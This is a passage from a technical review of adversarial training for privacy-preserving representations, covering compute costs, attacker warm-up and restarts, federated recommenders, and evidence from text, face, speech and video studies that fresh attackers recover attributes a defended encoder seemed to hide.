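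Here $P$ is the compute for pretraining, $N$ the number of rounds, $c_E$ the compute for one update of the encoder and task head, $c_A$ the compute for one attacker update, and $k$ the number of inner steps. $M$ is the number of settings tried, such as combinations of $\lambda$ and learning rate.

### A worked example

Although the attacker is usually a tiny network, $c_A$ isn't small, because each attacker update needs a forward pass through the current encoder to get the batch's representations. Suppose that this forward pass takes 1 unit of compute and the backward pass takes 2, a common rule of thumb. An encoder update then takes 3 units, ignoring the small task head. If training the attacker itself takes 0.2 units, an attacker update takes 1.2.

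| Method | Cost per round | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient reversal | 3.2 | 1.07 |
| Alternating, k = 1 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Alternating, k = 2 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Alternating, k = 5 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Alternating, k = 10 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

Gradient reversal is nearly free because the attacker and the encoder share one forward pass.

Adversarial training with $k=5$ for 10,000 rounds takes 90,000 units. Pretraining the encoder for 2,000 updates and then the attacker for 2,000 adds 8,400, for a total of 98,400. That is about 3.3 times the 30,000 units needed to train the undefended model, and pretraining accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

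Tuning takes far more computation. Combining five values of $\lambda$ with three learning rates gives 15 settings, which take about 1.48 million units in total, as much as 49 undefended runs. The undefended model needs its learning rate tuned too, so a fairer ratio is about 16 to 1. The developer can reuse pretrained networks across values of $\lambda$, which has no effect until adversarial training begins, but this reduces the total by only 7% in this example.

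The formula also leaves out the final test. Pittaluga's team trained new attackers for up to about five times as many iterations as the encoder, so a rigorous test can take longer than training the defence.

### What tuning looks like in practice

Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, hid gender and age at the same time, with one training attacker and one $\lambda$ for each. They tried six values of each $\lambda$, giving 36 pairs, and trained every pair on five splits of the data, for a total of 180 runs per dataset. Each run took 200 epochs (passes through the training data) plus 50 for the fresh attackers, so the search took 36,000 epochs of training and 9,000 of testing per dataset. A single undefended setting would have needed 1,000 epochs of training across the five splits.

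A smaller search over $\lambda$ would have been risky. On the film ratings, gender leakage dropped sharply once the gender $\lambda$ reached 200, was lowest at 400, and rose again from 600. At $\lambda=1$, where Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule ends, gender leakage could be slightly worse than with no defence. The useful values were so large because the recommendation loss was much bigger than the attackers' losses, so a $\lambda$ that works for one model is a poor guide to the value another model needs. Using one split instead of five would also have been risky. The best setting cut a fresh attacker's balanced accuracy on gender from 69.8% to 57.1%, but the standard deviation across splits was 5.7 points.

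These extra steps are practical for small models. Klein and Nabi, who also chose their loss weights by grid search, report total training times of about four hours for CIFAR-100 and Adult and a day for CelebA on moderately powerful graphics cards. Multiplying the training time matters more when a single undefended run already takes weeks.

### Why a cold attacker needs a warm-up

In the toy game, an attacker that starts at $v=0$ gives the encoder no gradient, and one that starts with the two groups reversed leads the encoder to push them further apart. Early rounds against an untrained attacker can therefore increase leakage.

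The remedy is to freeze the encoder and train the attacker alone first. With $w=1$ and a step size of 0.1, an attacker starting at $v=0$ needs about 40 updates to reach $v=1.3$, where the encoder's gradient is strongest. After about 1,500 updates, $v$ reaches 5 and the gradient falls to 0.03, about an eighth of its peak. A warm-up can therefore be too short or too long, and the attacker's accuracy can't be used to detect either problem, because in this example it is 100% from the first update.

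Even a well-judged lead doesn't last once the encoder starts moving. Give the encoder two outputs instead of one, and let it write the attribute in a direction that it can rotate:

$$z = a\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

At the end of the warm-up, $\theta=0$ and the attacker has learned a weight of 1.3 on the first output. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.79. If the encoder rotates by 60°, that probability falls to 0.66. At 90° it is 0.5 and the attacker's loss is 0.69, the same as under perfect privacy, even though the second output fully reveals the attribute.

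The attacker needs about 40 more updates to learn to read the second output equally well. That takes 40 rounds with $k=1$, during which the encoder can rotate again, and eight with $k=5$. So pretraining can replace the first few rounds of attacker training, but not the inner steps. A higher learning rate for the attacker also helps it keep up, without extra passes through the encoder.

Published schedules differ widely in how much training they devote to warm-up and pretraining. Pittaluga's team gave the attacker a head start of 5,000 iterations, less than 1% of the encoder's total. Klein and Nabi used the first half of all epochs to train the encoder to produce useful representations before adding the adversary. Ganin and Lempitsky increased $\lambda$ gradually, which needs no extra computation.

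### How many inner steps are enough

Alsulaimawi and Liu (2026) varied $k$ directly in *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release*. Their encoder, the Gaussian Privacy Protector (GPP), adds random noise to its output, so the same input gives a slightly different representation each time. The inputs were pairs of handwritten digits. The task was to predict their sum, and the sensitive attribute was whether the sum was odd or even.

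The paper measures success by AUC. The attacker's AUC is the probability that it gives a random odd case a higher "odd" score than a random even one, so 0.5 is chance. The paper gives no timings, so the last column uses the assumed costs from the worked example.

| Inner steps k | Utility AUC | Fresh attacker's AUC | Gap from chance | Assumed cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.891 | 0.391 | 3.0 |
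| 1 | 0.979 | 0.623 | 0.123 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 0.531 | 0.031 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.519 | 0.019 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.512 | 0.012 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.508 | 0.008 | 15.0 |

With one attacker update per round, as in gradient reversal, a substantial leak remained, and a second update removed most of it. The benefit of going beyond $k=2$ is doubtful. The attacker's AUC differed by 0.023 between single runs at $k=2$ and $k=10$, which could be chance, since its standard deviation over ten repeats at $k=2$ was 0.012. Going from $k=2$ to $k=10$ would also nearly triple the compute per round, under the assumed compute requirements. Alsulaimawi and Liu use $k=2$ by default.

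But the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of training the attacker. In the published algorithm, the same inner loop also trains the task head, so raising $k$ gives both networks more training. If $k=0$ is taken literally, both keep their random starting weights while the encoder trains.

These figures come from a newly trained attacker with the same two-hidden-layer design (256 and 128 units) as the training attacker. It was trained for 30 epochs at one learning rate. Alsulaimawi and Liu didn't tune it, and they acknowledge that a much larger one might recover more information.

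Eid and colleagues retested their models with their larger attacker, trying four learning rates. Against the undefended model, it raised attack accuracy only from 56.4% to 57.2%. Against their proposed defence, it did worse than the small attacker, at 53.5% instead of 55.2%. They suggest that it may have overfitted, because they chose its learning rate by its accuracy on its own training data. A developer who uses a larger attacker therefore has reason to keep the small one too and report the result of whichever does better.

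GPP's utility figures need even more careful interpretation than its privacy figures. The sum determines parity (whether the sum is odd or even), so if a representation hides parity perfectly, nobody can use it to guess the sum correctly more than half the time.

This loss barely lowers AUC. Suppose each representation narrows the sum to two neighbouring values, such as 6 or 7, both equally likely. Parity is then perfectly hidden, and the best guess at the sum is right 50% of the time, but the AUC averaged over the 19 possible sums is still about 0.97. GPP's utility at $k=10$ was almost exactly the same, so the small fall from 0.982 to 0.971 may hide a large fall in accuracy.

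The paper's threat model lets the attacker see both the true sum and the representation, so the attacker could compute the parity without any training. In the ablation, the attacker saw only the representation.

### Pretraining in a federated recommender

In a federated recommender, each person's viewing history stays on their own phone. The phone trains on that history and sends its updates to a server, which merges them into a shared model. The users' representations can still reveal gender and age.

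Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2*, put an attacker into this system and identified a cold-start problem, where training is unstable while the attacker is still untrained. They say traditional adversarial methods need pretraining to stabilise training, but the work they cite for this, by Ganhör and colleagues, describes no pretraining. Ganhör and colleagues trained the recommender and the attacker together from the start by gradient reversal, for 200 epochs on film ratings and 100 on music. They trained only the fresh attacker separately. Their work is evidence that adversarial training can run without a warm-up, at least when all the data is in one place.

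Li and colleagues argue that pretraining is poorly suited to federated training. Only a random 10% of users take part in each round, and users differ a lot, so an attacker trained on the first few samples may not generalise to other users.

Their alternative starts from a formula that sets the strength of the reversed gradient separately for each user:

$$\epsilon_u = \frac{\tau}{\lVert \text{gradient of the attacker's loss for user } u\rVert}.$$

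Multiplying the gradient by this strength gives it the same size, $\tau$, for every user, which would solve the vanishing gradient that a confident attacker causes. But the phone would have to compute the gradient's size at every step, so Li and colleagues replaced the formula with a simpler rule. The phone applies the reversed gradient at a fixed strength if the attacker guesses the user's attribute correctly, and at zero strength otherwise. This rule needs no pretraining, but it loses the rescaling that would have helped against a confident attacker.

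They tested it on three federated recommenders. The table gives the results for gender on MovieLens-1M, averaged over three runs, and the length of pretraining they tried as an alternative.

| Recommender | Pretraining tried, and full training (epochs) | Attacker's balanced accuracy, undefended → defended | NDCG, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNCF | 100, 800 | 0.703 → 0.514 | 0.390 → 0.352 |
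| FedVAE | 50, 400 | 0.720 → 0.554 | 0.417 → 0.399 |
| FedRAP | 10, 200 | 0.709 → 0.628 | 0.238 → 0.244 |

A competing defence that adds noise to the model's parameters did worse on both measures for all three recommenders. For FedNCF, it left the attacker's score at 0.618 and cut NDCG to 0.308.

The test was fairly weak, though. Its attacker had one hidden layer of 100 units, like the training attacker, and trained on a fifth of the users. That was fewer than 700 people, because the team had balanced the data by gender and MovieLens-1M has only 1,709 women. For the defended FedVAE, the paper reports an F1 score of 0.42 beside the balanced accuracy of 0.55. On gender-balanced data, the version of F1 that the paper names should nearly equal balanced accuracy. If the team instead averaged F1 over the two classes, the gap would suggest that the attacker predicted the same gender for almost everyone,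 which is a sign of poor training.

### The ablation in which pretraining protected worst

Li and colleagues compared three strategies on the film data with gender as the attribute: their rule, adversarial training from the first epoch with no warm-up, and pretraining the attacker first. Pretraining, the standard remedy for a cold start, protected gender worst. The other two protected it about equally well, but the rule gave the best recommendations and training without a warm-up gave the worst.

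They attribute the poor protection to random sampling, which leaves the pretrained attacker unable to generalise. That explanation fits FedRAP best, with its 10 epochs of pretraining. If each epoch samples 10% of users, about 35% of them never take part. With the 50 epochs used for FedVAE and FedNCF, fewer than 1% are left out, so there may be another cause. What the attacker learned in pretraining may have become out of date, or its predictions may have become too confident to provide a useful gradient. The comparison used only one length of pretraining for each recommender, so it can't separate these causes, and a shorter warm-up might have worked better.

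### When a wrong guess switches protection off

In the toy game, the rule keeps a confidently wrong attacker from pushing the groups further apart, because the encoder then stays where it is. The encoder also stops soon after $w$ passes zero, instead of continuing until the groups have swapped positions.

But a wrong guess doesn't mean the representation is private. At $w=1$ and $v=-1$, the representation reveals the attribute completely and nobody gets any protection. If the attacker keeps training, this lasts only about 16 updates at a step size of 0.1. If the phone also skips the attacker's update, the attacker stays wrong and protection never starts. The paper's equations switch off only the reversed gradient, but its text says that adversarial training "is skipped", so anyone implementing the rule should make sure the attacker still trains.

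An attacker that answers "male" for everyone would trigger protection only for men. Real attackers make more selective mistakes. For example, a training attacker that judges gender mainly by interest in action films will repeatedly misjudge women who watch a lot of them. These women get little protection, though a fresh attacker might identify them as women from other films. A developer could check for this by measuring a fresh attacker's accuracy separately on the users the training attacker usually got wrong.

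The rule saves little computing time, cutting an adversarial training step from 8.49 to 7.99 milliseconds. It mainly saves the developer from having to choose or run a pretraining phase.

Adding an attacker also creates a new leak in this setting. The phone sends the attacker's gradients to the server, and each update comes from a single person. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at each of the attacker's outputs is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the output is for the true class. Only the true class has a negative gradient, so the sign can reveal the person's gender. A server using these gradients reconstructed the label up to 90% of the time with FedVAE.

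Li and colleagues countered this by multiplying signals inside the attacker by random noise, which reduced the server's success to 58%. A training step with the noise took 8.08 milliseconds, still slightly less than the original. However, more noise weakened the attacker, which left more gender information in the representations.

### Playing the game on a frozen model

A developer can reduce computation much further by leaving the encoder alone and training a small extra layer on its output. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invisible Shortcuts* to remove traces of how a photograph was taken and processed, such as the camera's make and the amount of JPEG compression. Vision models pick up these traces because they correlate with content. For instance, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The aim was reliability rather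 than privacy, but the method uses the same adversarial game.

The defender was a single linear layer with as many outputs as inputs, and the attacker was a linear classifier that predicted the compression settings. The attacker trained for 10 epochs with the layer fixed, then the layer trained for 10 epochs with the attacker fixed, and this cycle was repeated ten times. The layer's loss was lower when its outputs stayed close to the original features, when photographs with the same compression settings were farther apart, and when the attacker's predictions were closer to uniform. The layer began as the identity, which copies its input, so training started from a fully useful representation.

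On the earlier assumptions, training a whole network for 300 epochs, as this team did for its own models, takes 900 units of computation per batch. A frozen encoder needs only one forward pass per batch, or 1 unit, if the developer stores its output. For ResNet50, a standard image network, each later pass through the linear layer takes roughly a thousandth as much arithmetic as a pass through the network, so inner steps, warm-up and a wide search over $\lambda$ all take little computation.

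The table shows how well a new linear classifier could predict four attributes from ResNet50's features before and after this treatment. Chance levels are calculated as if all classes were equally common.

| Attribute | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 16.7% | 37.3% | 31.2% |
| Resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 56.1% |
| Camera make | 11.1% | 23.8% | 19.4% |
| Aperture | 5.9% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

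Accuracy at recognising what the photograph showed fell only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.2%. The layer had been trained only against compression, so the drops for resizing and camera make are encouraging. But it would be a weak privacy defence, because for compression it removed only about 30% of the classifier's advantage over chance.

It may have removed even less information than that. A linear layer with as many outputs as inputs can usually be inverted. Unless it flattens some directions completely, a linear classifier on the new features can do anything that one on the old features could. The accuracies may therefore be lower partly because the layer shrank some directions, which makes them harder to learn from in a limited training run. An attacker who rescaled the features first might recover much of the lost accuracy, but the study didn't test such an attacker or a nonlinear one.

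A more flexible layer could remove more information, but it is also more likely to damage the features. The term that rewarded staying close to the original made little difference to recognition with a linear layer, but was crucial with a small multi-layer network.

*TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) also froze the attacker. It defended the features of CLIP, a widely used vision model, against reconstruction of the original photograph. The attacker was an image generator already trained to redraw photographs from CLIP features, and it stayed fixed while a small network learned to alter the features. This sets $k=0$ and avoids the instability of alternating updates. Unlike the attacker in GPP's row for $k=0$, this one was already very strong when the small network began training. Each update of the small network still takes a fair amount of computation, because the error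 signal has to pass back through the generator.

A frozen attacker is out of date as soon as the features change, so the small network could defeat it by disguising the photograph's details instead of removing them. Athanasiou and colleagues therefore retrained the generator on the altered features for the final test. They report that the redrawn images were 2.5 times as far from the originals on DreamSim, which measures how different two images look to people, while classification accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unprotected model's.

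## Why a defence that beats its training attacker can fail against a new one

By the end of training, the encoder has had thousands of updates aimed at defeating one particular attacker, so that attacker's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a new one would do. The *gap* is a new attacker's accuracy minus the training attacker's. In the experiments by Pittaluga's team, training attackers stayed near 50% accuracy while new ones reached 65% to 85%.

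The two attackers' losses show what the gap means. Each loss is $H(S|Z)$ plus that attacker's own KL gap. If both attackers read the same frozen representation, $H(S|Z)$ is the same for both and cancels:

$$L_{\text{training}} - L_{\text{fresh}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{training}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fresh}}.$$

The difference between the fresh attacker's performance and the training attacker's measures how much more private information the fresh attacker extracts from the representation. It doesn't count information that both attackers miss, so a difference of zero can mean that the representation contains no private information or that the two attackers are equally poor at extracting it.

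### What a fresh attacker has in its favour

In the earlier example, the encoder escaped its training attacker by rotating the direction that encodes the attribute. That direction stops moving once the encoder is frozen, so a new attacker of the same design can learn it.

A new attacker can train for as many steps as its owner will pay for, while the training attacker gets only $k$ updates before the encoder changes again. The new attacker can also use a different architecture, one that can represent patterns the training attacker couldn't.

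A new attacker can use cues that the training attacker did not use. Suppose a representation contains two cues to gender, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and the training attacker has learned only the stronger one. The encoder scrambles that cue, and the attacker's accuracy falls to 50%. A new attacker then learns the weaker cue and is right 70% of the time.

### Text: same design, same data

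The best-known test gave the fresh attacker almost none of these advantages. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets. In one task it predicted whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, and in another whether the tweet mentioned another user. During training, a gradient-reversal attacker with one hidden layer tried to infer the writer's race, gender or age. (The race labels were predicted from dialect and location.) The fresh attacker had the same architecture as the training attacker and used the same training and test tweets.

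Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing scores 50%. Someone whose attacker scores below 50% can reverse its answers, so the table gives each attacker's distance from 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and hidden attribute | Fresh attacker, no defence | Training attacker | Fresh attacker, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 14.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Mentions, race | 21.5 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
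| Mentions, gender | 10.1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Mentions, age | 9.4 | 0.4 | 7.3 |

For gender, the defence appears to have removed 95% of the attacker's advantage by the training attacker's score, but only 16% by the fresh attacker's score. The two attackers had the same design and data, so extra training against a fixed defence was enough to cause the difference.

Overfitting does not seem to explain this failure, because the encoder also leaked information about the tweets it trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Race leaked even more there, at 64.3% accuracy on the mentions task. An attacker applied to 166,000 new tweets also did better than the original attacker, with 59.7% accuracy instead of 56.0% for race on the sentiment task.

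Rare words accounted for part of the leak. The researchers trained ten encoders and ten attackers, then looked at the tweets that at least nine attackers classified correctly. Words in those tweets were significantly rarer than words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. If one group uses a rare word more than the other, the encoder has little chance to learn to hide that difference, because the word gets few updates during training. But most of the leak came from the recurrent part of the network, which combines the words. The attacker scored 59.3% when the researchers joined a defended recurrent part to undefended word vectors, and 67.8% when they joined an undefended recurrent part to defended word vectors.

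The gender and age results come from only 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. Some of an attacker's success might come from recognising individual writers, so a stricter test would use people who are not in the attacker's training data.

### Faces, places and health records

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) repeated the exercise on seven datasets, again using a fresh attacker with the same design as the training attacker. They use *overlearning* to mean that a model learns information its task doesn't need, as when a network trained to recognise gender in photographs also learns to recognise race. An earlier study of the same kind of defence had reported much lower leakage, but it tested with a logistic regression, a weaker attacker than the network the encoder had already beaten.

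| Data and hidden attribute | Commonest answer | No defence | With defence | With defence, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| UTKFace photographs, race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| FaceScrub photographs, identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Places365, type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Tweets, author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
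| Yelp reviews, author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |
| PIPA, whether two faces come from one photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | not given |

On health records, the defence achieved almost nothing and lowered task accuracy by four points. On tweets, it lowered task accuracy by 18 points and the attacker's accuracy by four. It worked much better on Places365, where it cut the attacker's accuracy by more than half and lowered task accuracy by less than one point. Song and Shmatikov conclude that this kind of defence can't suppress overlearned information. That is too strong given the Places365 result, though the attacker's accuracy there was still far above guessing.

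The last column gives results for an attack called *de-censoring*, and shows how much the fresh attacker missed. In this attack, the attacker first trains a separate network to predict the sensitive attribute from raw inputs. That network's internal features are a good description of whatever reveals the attribute. The attacker then trains a small network to convert the defended representation into those features, and trains a classifier on the output.

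The conversion's only input is the defended representation, so it can't add information about the person. Any gain must come from information that was already there and that the plain attacker failed to use. On FaceScrub, the attack raised accuracy by about ten points, to above the plain attacker's accuracy with no defence. (The paper reports a gain of 12.2 points, which doesn't match its own accuracies.) So the accuracy of even a fresh, sensibly designed attacker trained for 50 epochs can substantially understate the leak.

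Increasing the weight on the adversary's loss did not solve the problem. On FaceScrub and the tweets, it hurt performance on the main task and lowered the attacker's accuracy only slightly or not at all. On UTKFace and Yelp, the new attacker did better as the weight increased.

An attacker who has the whole model can also read a layer that the defender never protected. When Song and Shmatikov defended the last layer of the FaceScrub network, an attacker could still take an earlier layer and fine-tune it to recognise identities. With the defence at its mildest setting, the fine-tuned model beat a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset by up to 7.4 points. Defending the first layer blocked this attack, but at the strongest setting it cut accuracy on the main task by 45 points.

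### Speech: people the attacker never met

A defence can also protect people outside its training data less well than those in it. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, studied speech recognition in which a phone encodes the audio and a server turns the representation into text. They aimed to hide who was speaking. Their training attacker had to identify the speaker in a recording from 251 known speakers.

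| Measure | Raw audio features | Encoder, no defence | Encoder, strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at naming a known speaker | 93.1% | 46.3% | 2.5% |
| Error rate at verifying a new speaker | 5.7% | 23.1% | 19.6% |
| Words transcribed wrongly | not given | 10.9% | 12.5% |

The first row looks like a success. For the second, the team trained a standard speaker-recognition system on the representations and tested it on 29 new speakers. Given a minute of someone's speech, the system had to decide whether another recording came from the same person. The error rate is measured at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right person. A lower rate means less privacy. The defence made the new speakers slightly easier to verify. With only 29 speakers, that change could be due to chance, although it appeared for both men and women. Either way, the test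 showed no benefit from adversarial training. Ordinary training for transcription had already removed much of the information about the speaker's identity, raising the error rate from 5.7% to 23.1%.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the training attacker was too small, that there were too few training speakers, and that naming a known speaker is a different task from comparing two recordings. Their experiment can't show which of these are right. The verifier was also trained on far more speech, about 1,400 hours (including artificially altered copies) against 97 for the training attacker. A real attacker could have the same advantage, since recorded speech is easy to collect.

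### Sentence embeddings

The results for sentence embeddings are more encouraging. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) first attacked undefended encoders that turn a sentence into a single vector. They recovered a large share of the words in each sentence using only queries to the encoder. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses that were right with the share of words found, ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across four encoders.

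They then trained two of the encoders against an attacker that predicted a sentence's words, and separately against one that predicted its author. The defences cut word recovery by about 30% and author identification by about 80%. Hiding the author barely affected the embeddings' usefulness on four language tasks, while hiding the words reduced it more, because the words carry most of the information those tasks need.

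The word defence also held up against attack methods it hadn't trained against. The training attacker made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each word. The final attacks included one that generated the words in sequence and one that used the encoder's weights to search for a matching sentence. The defence weakened the weight-based attack most.

The 80% figure comes from authorship attackers who had only 10 or 50 labelled sentences per author, and the attack that the paper describes trains a simple linear classifier on them. That suits the paper's scenario of an outsider with few labels. But a defence can make authorship hard to learn from 50 examples without removing the information that identifies authors, so an attacker with thousands of sentences per author might do much better.

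These tests used encoders from 2020 or earlier, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current language-model embeddings. But *PASS* (2025) and the 2026 retest by Eid's team support the general warning, since new attackers found leaks in adversarially trained encoders in both. The film-matching attack by Beková and Alves (2026) also suggests that undefended embeddings still reveal their inputs.

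### Training against several attackers

An encoder can overfit to one attacker, so Elazar and Goldberg trained it against several that differed only in their random starting weights. With five attackers, the gap between a new attacker's accuracy and 50% fell from 6.0 to 4.8 points for race on the sentiment task, from 8.5 to 4.1 for gender, and from 7.3 to 5.7 for age. But with two attackers, race leaked more than with one.

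Training also became less stable. With five attackers, accuracy on the main task (sentiment) stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten the model never learned the task. Summing the attackers' losses probably contributed, because the gradient five attackers send to the encoder can then be five times as large as the gradient from one. A single attacker with five times the weight also stopped the model from learning the sentiment task.

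A developer can avoid this by averaging the losses or by using only the strongest attacker in each round. Averaging keeps the total weight constant, but it dilutes the signal from an attacker that has found a leak the others missed. Using only the strongest attacker keeps that signal, but the encoder's target can change abruptly between rounds.

Making a single attacker larger is a simpler alternative. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) left open whether complex predictors need more complex adversaries. In the tweet experiments, a larger hidden layer helped for gender and age but not for race on the sentiment task. The best size was 8,000 units for gender and 500 for age.

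### Pushing the attackers to differ

Attackers that start from different random weights may still learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty for this. Let $h_i$ be the matrix of attacker $i$'s internal features for a batch of inputs. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\big\lVert h_i^{\top}h_j\big\rVert_F^2,$$

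where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the matrix's entries. It is zero when no feature of one attacker overlaps with any feature of another, so lowering it pushes the attackers to look for different traces of the attribute.

The task was to predict sentiment from tweets while hiding race, using training data in which race and sentiment were strongly correlated. The fairness measure is the difference between the two groups in how often the model correctly recognises a positive example. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

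| Training | Task accuracy | Fairness gap (points) | Accuracy at inferring race from the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.6% | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6% |
| One attacker | 74.3% | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3% |
| Three attackers | 74.1% | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3% |
| Three attackers with the penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5% |

The penalty made the predictions fairer and the runs more consistent, but it did not improve privacy. The test attacker was a linear classifier, simpler than the three-layer networks used in training, and it still inferred race about 84% of the time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested gives meaningful privacy. They attribute this partly to their encoder, in which only two layers on top of a frozen pretrained model could be trained.

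Using five or eight attackers instead of three brought little improvement. The penalty's weight also needs tuning, and the search covered values from $10^{-4}$ to $10^4$. If the weight is too high, training prioritises differences between the attackers, and they become bad at inferring race.

### Restarting the attackers

Kehrenberg and colleagues give two reasons for restarting the attacker, which discards what it has learned, in an appendix on the pitfalls of adversarial training. An encoder can learn to evade its attacker instead of removing the attribute, and the two networks can cycle no matter how large the attacker is. They think training the attacker to convergence before every encoder step doesn't prevent the cycling, because the encoder can still move the information somewhere else each time.

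They kept five attackers for coloured digits and reset each one with probability 0.2 at the end of every epoch, so an attacker lasted about five epochs. For face photographs they used ten attackers and a probability of 0.33, so an attacker lasted about three. Because the resets were independent, some experienced attackers almost always remained. For the digits, the chance that all five would reset together was about 0.03% per epoch. On census data they found that one attacker was enough. They published results for the complete method, which don't show how much the resets contributed.

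Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, did measure the contribution. Their encoder altered video from a smart camera so that a server could recognise what people were doing but not who they were. They trained it with an entropy loss against up to eight image-recognition networks of different sizes, and in each round they updated it against only the most confident network. Every 100 of the 800 rounds, they restarted all the attackers and paused the encoder's training while the new attackers trained.

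The table gives results on SBU, a dataset with eight kinds of interaction and 13 pairs of actors. The last column shows how accurately the strongest of ten new attackers recognised the pair.

| Training attackers | Action accuracy | Strongest fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| One | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| One, with restarts | 81.7% | 60.5% |
| Eight | 80.8% | 67.2% |
| Eight, with restarts | 82.2% | 47.7% |

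Restarts alone lowered the leak by 13 points, eight attackers alone by 6, and the two together by 26. The combination gave the largest gain from strengthening the attackers in any of these studies and reduced action accuracy by only one point. The resulting 47.7% is still about six times the 7.7% expected from guessing among 13 equally common pairs.

The gain was smaller or absent in some other tests. With gradient reversal instead of the entropy loss, restarts lowered the fresh attacker's accuracy only from 85.4% to 84.3%. On HMDB51, a second video dataset, the strongest attacker scored 70.1 on a set of visual attributes whether the encoder had trained against one attacker or against eight with restarts, compared with 77.3 on unaltered video. The encoder had learned to hide those attributes in a separate collection of photographs, so a mismatch between the photographs and the videos may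 have limited every version. In experiments on tweets, Elazar and Goldberg found that periodic resets did not improve on their other methods.

### What the extra attackers cost

Small attackers add little computation because they can share one pass through the encoder. Under the assumptions used earlier, a round takes 4.2 units of computation with one attacker, 5.0 with five and 5.6 with eight. Wu's team used a full image-recognition network for each attacker, so the computation would rise much more steeply.

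Training the attackers thoroughly takes more compute than adding them. In *Balancing out Bias* (2021), which used adversarial training as a baseline, the attacker trained for 60 epochs for every epoch of the main model. The encoder doesn't change during those 60 epochs, so a developer can compute the representations once and store them. Training then takes about 5 times the compute of undefended training with one attacker, and 13 times with three, as in the paper's diverse version. It would take 25 times the compute if every attacker update needed its own pass through the encoder.

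Restarts need no extra memory, but each new attacker has to repeat its warm-up, which may take many epochs.

### A sound test

With these remedies, a defence still needs a separate test. Wu and colleagues froze the encoder, trained ten networks that had not been used to train it, and reported the highest score among them. The other experiments suggest several additions to this procedure.

1. **Freeze the encoder and train every attacker from scratch.** An attacker that continues from its old weights may stay stuck. The 2.5% in the speech experiment came from the training attacker after five more epochs, not from a new network.
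2. **Use several families of attacker.** These should include a linear classifier, larger networks than the training attacker, and an attack like de-censoring. Feng's team also used attackers that weren't neural networks when they tested RAID.
3. **Train each one to saturation, and try several learning rates.**
4. **Vary the attackers' data.** The test should cover few labels and many, and people who appear in neither the encoder's nor the attacker's training data. Attackers don't need the defender's own data. When Song and Raghunathan trained their word-recovery attack on Wikipedia instead of books, its F1 score against one encoder fell only from 0.74 to 0.72.
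5. **Attack the undefended representation too.** If an attacker does badly even there, its failure against the defence means little.
6. **Choose the strongest attacker on one set of records and report its score on another.** Picking the best of ten on the test set itself exaggerates the leak. With 1,000 balanced test records, the luckiest of ten attackers that were only guessing would score about 52.4% on average.
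7. **Repeat the whole test on several training runs of the encoder.** The run with the least leakage may just be lucky.

Inspecting altered videos by eye can't replace testing them against new attackers. Wu's team asked 40 volunteers to identify private attributes, such as skin colour and whether a face was visible, in 30 altered videos. The volunteers' average F1 score fell from 0.97 on the original videos to 0.38, worse than random guessing. Neural networks tested on the same collection of videos lost only about a tenth of their score, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

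### Can any set of attackers prove safety?

No finite set of training attackers can guarantee that a defence will hold against a new one, because each attacker gives only a lower bound on how much information leaks. Wu and colleagues describe their ensemble as only a rough approximation of all possible attackers.

Failed attacks can still support a narrower claim, for example that attackers with 50 labelled examples and standard networks can't identify an author. That may be enough if the likely attacker is a curious business partner and the data loses its value quickly. It gives much less assurance for medical records, because someone can store the representations and attack them years later with better methods.

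A developer can make the claim more convincing by plotting attack accuracy against the attacker's model size and amount of data, and checking that it levels off. But a plateau is evidence only about the kinds of attack plotted. De-censoring, for example, raised attack accuracy on FaceScrub by ten points without changing the representation. A guarantee that covers every attacker has to come from how the defender produces the representation, such as by adding random noise of a known strength.

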